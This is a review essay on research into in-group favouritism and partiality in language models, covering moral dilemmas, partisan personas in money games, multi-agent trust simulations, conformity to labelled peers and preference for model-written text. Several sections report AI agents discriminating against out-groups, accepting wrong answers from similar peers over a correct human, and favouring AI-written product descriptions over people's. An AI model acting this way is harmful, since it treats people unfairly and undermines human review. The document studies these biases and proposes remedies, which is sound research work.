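In one case, the witness's best friend had committed a serious burglary. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting it was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. When asked what people do, it answered that they don't report it, out of loyalty and because betraying a friend is painful. In all six models, a closer relationship made reporting less likely and a more serious crime made it more likely, but the relationship mainly affected predictions of what people do.

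The study calls this an inconsistency and warns that advice from such models may seem detached from how people live. But someone can consistently believe that most people would protect a friend but shouldn't. The result is more interesting as evidence that these models can describe human partiality without adopting it in their default character. A persona might therefore bring out that partiality without adding new knowledge.

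The third question is also oddly worded. The prompt describes someone who sees a crime committed by "their best friend", then ends with the question "Do you report it in that situation?" It doesn't identify the model as the witness or the culprit as the model's friend. Taken literally, the question is whether to report a stranger's friend, which makes a high reporting rate less surprising. A version with "your best friend" would be a better test.

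The prediction that people report about half the time also needs checking against real behavior. The researchers compared a sample of 80 cases with the judgments of four people, but asked them whether each case *should* be reported, not whether people would report it. The gap between the models' answers also doesn't hold for every model. In one version of OLMo, a family of open models, predicted reporting was higher than the rate at which the model called reporting right (0.75 against 0.58).

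In all these cases, the relationship is with the wrongdoer, so the experiment tests leniency toward someone close. It doesn't vary the victim's group. It also can't show an in-group effect, because whether someone is a friend or a stranger doesn't determine whether they belong to one's own group.

### Strangers, friends and family

Other experiments change who benefits. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer then changed the hostages to "your family". They changed 178 dilemmas in this way and describe the change as a test of parochial altruism.

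The models became more willing to break the rule when someone close would benefit. Most of the shifts in the study were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule and vividly describing the victims' suffering each had a larger average effect on the models than family did. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family had the largest effect. It raised the share who would break the rule by 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for spelled-out consequences. So the models showed some partiality toward family, but it mattered less relative to other considerations than it did for people.

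Some of the models' shift may come from more sympathetic victims rather than partiality, since "your family" may bring to mind particular people, perhaps including children, whereas "hostages" is vague. Changing the hostages to a stranger's family would help separate the two effects.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it toward one person instead. In one version, the trolley is heading for your best friend, and pulling the lever kills a stranger instead. The paper reports that 75% of about 10 million online votes were for pulling the lever, but 13 of the 15 model versions tested refused.

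This could be reluctance to kill rather than impartiality. When the choice was between a good citizen and a criminal, 11 of the 15 also refused to pull the lever, although nobody's friend was involved. The comparison with people is also doubtful, because the published wording doesn't always match the scenario's name. For example, the "Mercy" scenario is about killing your mother, so some votes may belong to differently worded dilemmas.

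There is little more evidence on compatriots or members of rival groups. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) varied the identities of the people in 16 trolley prompts, but kept only one response to each, which is too few to compare groups. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger set of dilemmas that vary people's race, age and profession. It mainly found that models choose differently when given a dilemma as a picture rather than text. For example, they are more likely to put their own interests before loyalty to friends. Results from text alone may therefore not apply to a robot that uses a camera.

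### When is partiality justified?

Most people think a parent may save their own child before a stranger's. Philosophers disagree about why. Partialists hold that the relationship is itself a reason, so "she is my daughter" needs no further justification. Impartialists hold that, at the most basic level, everyone's interests count equally. They can still approve of parents who put their children first, because parents usually know what their children need and children do better when particular adults are responsible for them. But this justifies partiality only as far as it benefits people in general.

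The two views give different answers when favoring a relative does less good overall and no useful custom depends on it. *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026) summarizes several positions. Bernard Williams objected that a morality that demands impartiality everywhere can alienate people from their own projects and relationships. Peter Singer argues that we must make substantial sacrifices for distant strangers, which leaves much less room for favoring our own children. Samuel Scheffler holds that we have weighty special responsibilities to family and associates, but that justice limits them.

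Both sides can agree that many official roles require impartiality. A judge may spend her savings on her son, but she shouldn't preside at his trial. Partiality toward a large group is also harder to defend than partiality toward a family, because two strangers who share a religion may have no relationship. Some partialists think that fellow citizens have special duties to each other, but it would be hard to say the same of two people whose only connection is that they both overestimated the number of dots in a picture.

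Language models often endorse impartiality in the abstract. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), most models, unlike a sample of ordinary people, agreed strongly with statements of impartial beneficence, the idea that we should promote everyone's welfare equally. The smaller models agreed most strongly. But these are older models, and a model that agrees with a principle may not apply it.

A model has no family, so Williams's objection has less force against impartiality in its own decisions. The objection matters more when a model gives advice, because a user whose brother has committed fraud may have real obligations to him. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* notes that always giving loyalty little weight could favor some cultures' moral views over others, since many people in East and South Asia see duties as depending on role and relationship. Sauter and Schirmer suggest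 that a legal system might need to ignore relationships while a personal assistant takes account of them. An assistant that helps a user think through what he owes his brother is responding to the user's relationship, but that relationship wouldn't justify giving him worse advice because he and the assistant's persona had different religions.

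## January to September 2026: models that share out points and trust

The persona experiments described so far measured opinions, emotion ratings and moral judgments. In 2026, several researchers had models hand out things like money, points or friendly gestures. The money and points existed only in the prompt, so a model lost nothing real by giving them away. But people have played many of the same games, so the models' choices can be compared directly with theirs.

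### Partisans with life stories

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, had models play two games that political scientists use to measure how Americans treat the other party. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give a recipient, who has no say and can't return any. In the trust game, a sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes 4, the receiver gets 12 and could return 6, leaving both better off, or keep it all. A sender who passes more to members of their own party may like them more or just expect them to return more.

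The co-partisan gap is the average amount players give to their own party minus the average they give to the other party. Moon and colleagues calculated it separately for Democrats and Republicans, which makes this a crossed design.

Moon and colleagues compared four ways of building a persona. Three use a short description. In the fourth, which they call DeepBind, a model answers a long series of interview questions about an invented life, and another model discards answers that don't read like an interview. For each person in the original human experiments, they picked the invented interviewee with the most similar demographics and gave it the instructions that person had received. They used models with only pre-training, because post-training pushes a model toward a single helpful voice and makes it worse at predicting how ordinary people write.

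The human data come from two dictator games and two trust games, each with one gap per party. The last column below shows the average distance between the simulated and human gaps, calculated from the published figures for all three models (Mistral-Small, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen-2.5 72B). The human gaps average 1.48.

| Persona | What the prompt contains | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| QA | Questions and answers about age, party, income and so on | 0.51 |
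| Bio | A short biography ("I am a Republican") | 0.53 |
| Portray | The same in the second person ("You are a Republican") | 0.48 |
| DeepBind | A long interview about the person's life | 0.17 |

The personas favored their own party in all 96 comparisons, so even a short description is enough to reproduce the direction of the bias. But in 59 of 72 cases, the personas with short descriptions showed a smaller gap than real partisans do. By contrast, GPT-4o's progressive persona in the Moral Machine experiment was a caricature.

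The short personas were least accurate for Republicans. Real Republicans in a 2014 dictator game had a gap of 0.65, compared with 0.11 to 0.30 for the short personas and 0.58 to 0.73 for the long ones. With the QA persona, Qwen's Democrats had a gap of 1.66 and its Republicans 0.26, which implies a general preference of 0.70 for Democratic recipients. The people in that experiment and Qwen with the long interviews had almost no such preference.

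Other parts of the prompt mattered at least as much as the persona. Human gaps were much larger in a 2019 dictator game than in the 2014 one (2.46 versus 0.66 for Democrats), and the simulated gaps rose too, even with short personas. Something other than the life story must have caused most of that rise, possibly the wording of the instructions, the mix of participants, or the year, which Moon and colleagues stated in the prompt. They also filtered out implausible answers. In a dictator-game run with neither the year nor the filter, Mistral-Small's simulated Republicans gave members of both parties the same amount, 4.01. With the filter but not the year, their gap was 0.23.

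So the close match to people depends on prompt choices unrelated to party, and Moon and colleagues made those choices after the human results had been published. Predicting the result of a new experiment would be a harder test. Still, earlier persona studies lacked this comparison with real partisans, and it suggests that a detailed persona can portray partisan giving quite accurately. The comparison is much weaker evidence about assistants, because none of these models had been through post-training.

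### Groups of agents and groups of humans

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) returned to groups with no history and to payoff matrices like Tajfel's. They divided 64 agents into two groups. Each agent was a language model with a stored profile and a memory of earlier steps.

In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each giving points to two other agents. Columns closer to the first always gave the first recipient more points and the second fewer. Wang and colleagues used three kinds of matrix, which differ in how much one recipient loses when the other gains a point. As in Tajfel's first experiment, the two recipients belonged to the same group in some trials and to different groups in others.

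The agents' choices when dividing points between two members of the same group served as a baseline. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents shifted toward columns that favored their own group. The shift was statistically significant for all three kinds of matrix.

Wang and colleagues then told the agents that the other group was entirely human. The shift disappeared with all three matrices, and the agents' choices moved back toward the middle columns. This restraint depends on the agent believing that the other party is human, and it can fail when the agent is unsure.

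Wang and colleagues think the favoritism comes from patterns in human writing, and that a separate learned norm about how to treat people suppresses it. But the same result could appear if the favoritism persisted and a preference for humans canceled it out. Suppose an agent gives its own group a bonus of *s* and gives humans a bonus of *h*, whatever group it is in. Its gap in favor of other agents is then *s* − *h*, which is zero if the two bonuses are equal. A researcher could test this by telling the agent that it is human too. It should still choose the middle if it follows a norm of equal treatment, but favor humans by 2*s* if two equal bonuses had been canceling out. A norm seems more likely, because it would be a coincidence for the bonuses to cancel in all three matrices.

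The matrices also can't show whether an agent is trying to help its own group or beat the other one, because every step that gives its own group more points also improves that group's position relative to the other. The two aims conflicted in the Tajfel matrix discussed earlier, where a boy could put his group ahead only by accepting fewer points for it.

### Twenty agents and 500 turns

A small bias in a single choice could matter more if agents meet repeatedly and remember how earlier meetings went. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated this with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each run lasted 500 turns and had 20 agents, ten labeled "Kappa" and ten labeled "Tilon".

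On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions. Trust ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, and cooperation raised it by 0.20. A neutral reply changed nothing, and criticism lowered trust by 0.15. The other two actions were gossip and an offer of alliance. The prompt showed the agent its current trust in everyone and a short description of its own personality.

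In one run, a Kappa agent based on Qwen3-8B, with the personality "diplomatic and fair", met a Tilon agent and then another Kappa agent, and its trust in each was 0.50. It gave the Tilon a neutral greeting but complimented the other Kappa on its willingness to engage in constructive dialogue, although that agent had shown no more of it than the Tilon. One pair of replies could be chance, but the pattern held over thousands of turns. With labels visible, Llama-3.1-8B complimented members of its own group 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders, and gave outsiders more neutral replies.

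Lee reports two measures. The per-turn difference is how much more an average action toward an insider changes trust than an average action toward an outsider, and it comes directly from the models' choices. The trust gap is the difference between the agents' average trust in insiders and in outsiders after 500 turns, and it also depends on the simulation's rules.

| Model | Per-turn difference, labels visible | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap with scarcity |
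|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Under the rules, Llama's extra compliments produce a trust gap. It gave 11.9 more compliments per 100 meetings, and each one raises trust by 0.15, which makes a difference of about 0.018 per meeting. With 190 possible pairs of agents, each pair meets about 2.6 times in 500 turns. Since each compliment raises trust on both sides, the resulting gap would be about 0.05. The actual gap was 0.033, probably in part because trust can't rise above 1.

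Lee also estimated this amplification in separate simulations, where each percentage point of difference in compliments added about 0.012 to the trust gap. That estimate seems too high, since it would predict a gap of 0.14 for Llama. With different rules, the same choices could produce a much larger or much smaller gap.

The gap was still growing at turn 500, after only 25 actions per agent, and Lee expects longer runs to produce more inequality. But the agents almost never criticized or gossiped, and neutral replies don't lower trust, so trust could rise but rarely fall. If agents kept behaving the same way, every pair would eventually get close to the maximum and the gap would close. The gap might keep growing instead in a system where trust fades over time or where agents choose their own partners.

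The trust gap was close to zero for every model when the labels were hidden. Lee takes this as evidence that a group has to be visible before it causes discrimination. This is a useful check on the simulation, but the result was almost guaranteed, because an agent can't favor its own group if it doesn't know who belongs to it. A more informative test reduced the labels in each prompt from 21 to two, the agent's own and its partner's. The models kept between 34% and 80% of the trust gap.

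Falcon's results also suggest that the gap comes from lower trust in outsiders rather than higher trust in insiders. Its average trust was about 0.671 when labels were hidden. When they were visible, its trust was 0.670 for insiders and 0.624 for outsiders. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in human cooperation.

### Scarcity, rivalry and a single allocation

Competition for resources can worsen relations between groups of people. Lee tested whether the same happens with language models by limiting each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of its own turns. None of the six models became significantly more biased, and the average trust gap was smaller in all of them.

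This is a weak test of competition between groups, though, because the agents had personal budgets and neither group could win a prize from the other. The limit also turned some favors into neutral replies, which left less room to discriminate. Llama's gap was smaller for a different reason, which is that it hardly ever cooperated anyway. Under scarcity, it complimented 96% of insiders and 91% of outsiders.

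In another version of the experiment, Lee told agents about competition between the groups and the advantages of sticking together. If the models were only following a hint in the prompt, a stronger hint should have produced more favoritism. For four of the six models, the effect was smaller relative to the variation between runs. But three of those four now gave compliments on 98% to 99% of turns, so they had very little room to favor one group. The test therefore doesn't rule out hints as the cause of the favoritism in the main experiment.

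The reasons that agents gave suggest that some models assumed details about the groups that they hadn't been told. With labels visible, between 7% and 31% of these reasons mentioned Kappa or Tilon by name. Qwen3 justified one neutral reply with the words "Since we are from rival groups", although the standard prompt mentions no rivalry. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice, but this one seems to reflect the familiar expectation that groups compete, which Tajfel's boys may also have followed.

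Repeated meetings make it hard to isolate the label's effect. By turn 300, an agent may compliment an insider because of the label or because the two already trust each other. A second 2026 paper by Lee, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, avoids this problem by using a single choice. As Chen (2026) describes the design in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents learn which arbitrary group they are in, then make one allocation in which they give up nothing. The agents favored their own group, and the effect was stronger among members of a minority. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, also cite Lee's paper as showing that arbitrary groups reproduce the minimal-group effect in models.

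Together with Wang and colleagues' results, this makes it fairly well established that labels affect how at least some models allocate points when they give up nothing themselves. It is unclear how large the effect would be if they had to give something up, since Chen found that the effect is inflated when they don't.

### One sentence of personality

Lee's agents had personalities as well as groups, and Lee shuffled the personalities between runs so that neither group would consistently get the friendlier ones. Many persona experiments don't do this, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a preprint that first appeared in August, gives a reason to worry about the omission.

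The preprint covers five classic psychology experiments, four of them run only on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt contained either no persona or one of two single-sentence personas. The agreeable persona was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony. The skeptical persona was independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. Neither persona assigned the model to a group, although the minimal-group task did.

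Each experiment also came in four versions. The prompt either named the psychological experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the material was either the textbook original or an invented equivalent. The minimal-group experiment, for example, used either the Klee and Kandinsky groups or groups with nonsense names whose members were assigned by coin flip. These variations matter because a model's training data probably includes Tajfel's experiment and its expected result.

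The skeptical sentence had a different effect in each experiment:

- **Conformity.** With no persona, and with the experiment named, the model went along with a unanimous wrong majority on 83% of the textbook trials. The skeptical sentence eliminated this.
- **Framing.** People choose a safe option more often when its results are described as gains than when the same results are described as losses. With no persona, the model did this too, by 62 percentage points in the named textbook version. With the skeptical persona it did the opposite, by 32 points.
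- **Anchoring.** The model's estimates of invented quantities stayed very close to whatever number the prompt mentioned first, with or without the persona.
- **Minimal groups.** In the named textbook version, the difference between what the two groups received was 22% to 25% of the points, both with no persona and with the agreeable one. The skeptical sentence cut it to about 8%.

The fifth experiment tested whether the model would stick with a failing project because of money already spent. It hardly ever did, so there was no effect for a persona to change.

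In the minimal-group task, the skeptical sentence changed the split from roughly 61/39 to 54/46, a large change for a sentence that mentions neither the groups nor the points. A researcher who gave one group skeptical personas and the other agreeable ones could easily mistake the effect of the personas for a difference between the groups.

The conformity result is less surprising than it looks, because "comfortable disagreeing with others" is almost an instruction not to conform. The preprint acknowledges this overlap. It treats the personas as instructions and does not claim that the model has taken on a personality. The favoritism result is less affected by this overlap, but it comes from one model and one pair of sentences.

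Refusals complicate the favoritism result further. The model sometimes declined to divide the points at all, and it did so much more often when it had no persona:

| Refusals in the minimal-group task | No persona | Agreeable | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook groups, presented as routine | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook groups, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented groups, presented as routine | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
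| Invented groups, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The analysis software at first counted these refusals as unreadable output because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones.

The favoritism scores leave out refusals, so they compare different selections of answers. This probably doesn't account for the whole effect of the skeptical sentence. If every refused allocation in the named textbook version had been an even split, the score without a persona would still be about 16%, twice the skeptical score. It would be lower if some had favored the other group.

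The refusals also make the no-persona run a less reliable baseline, because they removed up to a quarter of its answers but almost none from the persona runs. A model that refuses whenever a choice looks discriminatory would appear either more neutral or less neutral, depending on which choices it refused.

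## 2026: whose wrong answer does a model accept?

A model that believes its own group too readily could do more harm than one that gives its group a few extra points in a simulation, because a user may end up with a wrong answer. Several experiments, most of them from 2026, test whether models do this by showing them other participants' wrong answers and varying who those participants are said to be.

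### A similar peer and a dissimilar one

In *Truth or Tribe*, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B play personas from a large set of synthetic Americans. Each model first answers a multiple-choice question alone. It then sees the answers of two peers, one with a persona like its own and one with a different persona, and answers again. In the main test, the two peers give different wrong answers.

The researchers measure favoritism with the Tribe Coefficient, which is the rate at which the model adopts the similar peer's error minus the rate at which it adopts the dissimilar peer's error. If the rates are 30% and 10%, the coefficient is 20 points. If the model adopts each peer's error 40% of the time, the coefficient is zero, so a zero doesn't mean that the model resists errors.

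The researchers varied the similarity by generating six versions of each persona, from "completely unrelated" (0) to "almost same" (1). The gap in the table below is the similar peer's score minus the dissimilar peer's. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

| Tribe Coefficient, in points | Gap 0.2 | Gap 0.4 | Gap 0.6 | Gap 0.8 | Gap 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
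| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −2.7 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 35.5 |

At the largest gap, GPT-4o's second answer was correct 52.8% of the time. If all its wrong answers came from one of the two peers, it accepted the similar peer's wrong answer about 34% of the time and the dissimilar peer's about 13%. At the smallest gap, the same calculation gives 22% and 18%.

In another version, one of the peers is right. With the largest gap, GPT-4o scored 87% when the similar peer had the correct answer and 58% when the dissimilar peer did. That 58% is only about 5 points above its score when both peers were wrong, so the dissimilar peer's correct answer hardly helped. It helped Qwen3-8B more, raising its score from 28% to 50%, but a correct answer from the similar peer raised it to 86%.

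Similarity mattered much less when the model received an answer from only one peer. Qwen3-8B accepted 75.5% of the errors from similar peers and 72.6% from dissimilar ones, while GPT-4o accepted 38.3% and 30.8%. So a similar persona seems to matter most when the model has to choose between two peers who disagree.

The researchers write that they counted only questions the model had first answered correctly, but the published figures don't match this. If GPT-4o had first answered every question correctly, accepting 38.3% of the similar peers' errors would have raised its error rate by at least 38.3 points. It rose by only 20.1 points, so nearly half of the errors it accepted probably replaced errors it would have made anyway. Relying on a peer is more reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer.

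Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older and easier exam set, GPT-4o showed more favoritism in the subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70). The researchers suggest that models fall back on identity when a task is hard. But the correlation may also arise because a model that is sure of its answer ignores both peers, which leaves little room for favoritism to appear.

### Is the similar peer also the better expert?

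The paper's sample prompt casts the model as a 35-year-old software engineer and asks for the capital of France. The two peers are a data scientist who emphasizes analytical thinking and an artist who values intuition over technical analysis. Someone with no loyalty to engineers might still trust the data scientist more on a factual question.

When the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2", the coefficient fell close to zero, which shows that the descriptions cause the favoritism. But anonymity removes information about both expertise and similarity, so this test doesn't separate their effects.

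The variety of personas should partly cancel out a general preference for technical people, as in the crossed design, because when the model plays an artist, its similar peer will probably be another artist. The preference would cancel completely only if the similar and dissimilar peers were equally expert on average, and the researchers don't compare their expertise. A more direct test would keep the data scientist and the artist as the two peers and switch the model's persona between engineer and artist. If the model still preferred the data scientist when it played an artist, expertise would be the better explanation.

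A third explanation is role-play. A model playing a software engineer may treat a similar person's answer as a clue to what its character would say. It could then accept the answer without treating it as factually reliable.

The researchers tried three remedies on GPT-4o, and all of them reduced the coefficient:

- an instruction to stay in character but judge each answer only by whether it is correct, whatever the peer's background
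- a procedure in which the model lists reasons why each answer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, and only then decides
- a procedure in which the model imagines the views of a "Logician" and a "Skeptic" before deciding

The first remedy was the simplest and worked best. This fits the role-play explanation, because the instruction separates the character from the judgment of facts. It is also easy to apply for anyone who runs agents with personas. But the instruction names the exact bias that the test measures, and it could make a model ignore relevant background, such as a pharmacist's training when the question is about a drug.

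### Shared politics

Political agreement is a kind of similarity that shouldn't signal expertise on most questions. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) tested its effect on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

They began by recreating a 1966 experiment by Milton Rokeach and Louis Mezei. A participant discusses a topic with two Black people and two white people. One person of each race agrees with the participant, and the other two disagree. The participant then picks two of the four to have coffee or work with. People chose the two who agreed with them 20% to 40% of the time in the campus version and about 60% of the time in a version with job applicants. Someone picking at random would choose that pair 17% of the time. The models chose it 93% (GPT-3.5), 67% (Qwen) and 66% (Llama) of the time on average, and they still mostly chose people who agreed with them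 when arbitrary groups replaced race.

Wanting coffee with someone who agrees with you isn't a mistake. The second experiment is more relevant, because there the preference had a price. An agent learned about several sources by watching them state political views and sort sentences by a made-up pattern that had nothing to do with politics. Some sources shared the agent's politics 80% of the time but were right about the pattern only 50% of the time. Others shared its politics 20% of the time and were right 80% of the time. When the agent had to consult one or the other, it usually chose the source that shared its politics:

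| Share choosing the like-minded, less accurate source | No remedy | Reminder about accuracy | "Global political citizen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 89% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 83% | 65% | 95% |

The last column shows results from a prompt that described the agent as open to people of other parties. That prompt made two of the three models more partisan in their choices. Reminding the agents to be accurate helped Qwen considerably and the others only a little.

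Agents could make these choices because they overestimate the accuracy of like-minded sources, rather than out of loyalty. In the human experiment that Borah and colleagues adapted, people wrongly concluded that those who shared their politics were also better at the unrelated task. An agent could make the same mistake by treating agreement with its political views as evidence that a source is accurate. A researcher could test this by asking the agent to estimate each source's accuracy before it chooses.

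### Seven peers with only a label

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, removed most of these clues. They tested 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks, from comparing line lengths to school science and logic puzzles. Each model first answered the questions alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it got right, this time showing it the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. The researchers had fixed these answers in advance, and each was just a letter with no argument. *Conformity* is the share of these repeated trials in which the model switched to the peers' answer.

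With no groups in the prompt, conformity averaged 13.3%. Soffer and colleagues then added one sentence that assigned the model to a group, and they put a label next to each peer's answer. They used three kinds of group: arbitrary colors ("Group Blue" and "Group Green"), AI systems and humans, and families of models.

| Conformity | In-group majority | Out-group majority | In-group, with reasoning | Out-group, with reasoning |
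|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The color groups give the clearest result and the largest gap, at 12.2 points. The labels Blue and Green don't indicate expertise. Soffer and colleagues got nearly the same results when they swapped the colors, so a general preference for one color can't explain the gap. Most of the gap comes from rejecting outsiders, since the out-group label lowered conformity by 9.1 points and the in-group label raised it by 3.1.

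The other two comparisons are less conclusive because Soffer and colleagues always gave the models their real identity. No model played a human, so the 5.6-point gap between AI and human majorities could reflect a general preference for answers from AI systems. The outsiders in the family test were always "GPT models", and Llama, Gemma and Qwen models might all distrust answers with that label. Testing Llama models with Qwen peers, and Qwen models with Llama peers, would have ruled this out.

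Human majorities were the only out-group that the models did not significantly discount. Similarly, the agents in the allocation task stopped favoring their own group once they believed the other group was human. Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach models to defer to people. A simpler explanation they offer is that a model may assume unlabeled "participants" in a study are human. If so, the run with no groups already had a human majority, and adding the label changed little.

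### How people compare

Soffer and colleagues compare these figures with a human experiment by Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*. They report that people conformed 58% of the time with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group one, against a baseline of 32%. In percentage points, the effect in people is far larger than in the models. Relative to baseline, an out-group majority reduced conformity by similar amounts, 68% in models given color labels and 75% in people. An in-group majority raised it by 23% in those models, compared with 81% in people.

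The 32% baseline may come from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others unanimously give a wrong answer. Soffer and colleagues give the same figure for those experiments, whose participants faced a larger majority. Knowt's *Abrams et al. (1990)*, a set of student notes and so a weak source, lists only in-group and out-group conditions for the 1990 experiment, each with public or private answers. The notes also describe the in-group as fellow psychology students and the out-group as students of ancient history. Those are real groups, so the color groups are not an exact equivalent.

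### One peer who gets it right

In Asch's experiments, a single person who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. With no group labels, one correct peer among the seven left the models' average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more.

With labels, the effect depended on which group the correct peer belonged to:

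| Conformity to the wrong majority | No correct peer | Correct peer from the in-group | Correct peer from the out-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group majority | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group majority | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The 21.4% figure is surprising because models became more likely to follow a wrong in-group majority after an outsider gave the right answer. This could happen if models move toward whatever insiders answer and away from whatever outsiders answer, so that an outsider's support makes them less likely to choose the correct option. The same tendency would explain the 5.2% figure, where the only insider gives the correct answer.

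The models' resistance to outsiders improved their accuracy in the main test only because the majority was always wrong, so it isn't a virtue. Soffer and colleagues worry about a human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved something. In the version of their test with AI and human peers, a correct answer from a human should have reduced conformity to a wrong AI majority, but conformity was slightly higher with one (20.0%) than with no correct peer (17.4%).

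### Reasoning first, and trusting credentials

The conformity figures above come from models that had to answer immediately, except in the two columns marked "with reasoning". When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity with no groups fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the average gap between in-group and out-group majorities fell from 9.1 points to 2.5. The color labels still had a small but statistically significant effect in both directions, but a correct outsider no longer made the models follow a wrong in-group majority significantly more often.

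Reasoning is therefore a promising remedy, and nobody has to know in advance which bias to warn about. It takes more computing time, though, and Soffer and colleagues point out that developers who skip it to save money may bring the favoritism back. Reasoning may also make a model too independent. Soffer and colleagues cite Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), who found that it made models less willing to accept a consensus even when it was correct. Another option is to have each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, so that labels can't affect its first judgment.

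Soffer and colleagues also tested labels about peers' reliability. They described the peers as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned", or as having passed or not passed a safety audit. When the model had no such label itself, conformity was 19.6% with a certified majority and 6.2% with an uncertified one. This 13.4-point gap is larger than the average gap from group membership, even though the model belonged to neither group. When they told the model that it was uncertified too, it followed an uncertified majority more readily, but no more than it followed peers without labels. A claim about peers' reliability can therefore affect conformity more than shared membership does, which is a reason to take the expertise explanation of *Truth or Tribe* seriously.

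### A taste for text written by models

A model might also favor its own kind without seeing a label, if it can tell from the style who wrote something. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *AI–AI bias*, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had one description by a person and others by five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The same five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair of descriptions in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written each description.

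| Share choosing the model-written version | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues treat people's choices as a rough measure of quality. They see a bias that could amount to discrimination against humans, because models usually chose the model-written version more often than people did. The human sample is small, but the difference for products is too large to dismiss easily.

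Whether this is group loyalty is much less clear. The prompts didn't identify the authors, so the models could have been responding to fluent, familiar prose without treating its author as a member of their group. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the crossed design to check whether each model preferred its own writing in particular.

For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over the human version 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, a difference chance could easily produce. The study would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest,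 though the data are public.

So these models preferred the same kind of prose. Żatuchin's review of other research points to familiarity as a cause. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote competing answers in a single style, which reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

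The loyalty explanation could still hold if the relevant group is AI in general rather than one particular model. Comparing AI text with human text can't settle this, because the style changes along with the author. To separate style from authorship, a researcher would have to tell the model that a person wrote the AI text and that an AI wrote the human text. Labels can have an effect of their own, since Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), also in Żatuchin's review, found that marking an answer as the judge's own changed its score.

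The harm to someone who writes their own product descriptions is the same either way. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a model's writing help so that other models will choose what they offer.

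## October 2026: what remains when giving has a cost

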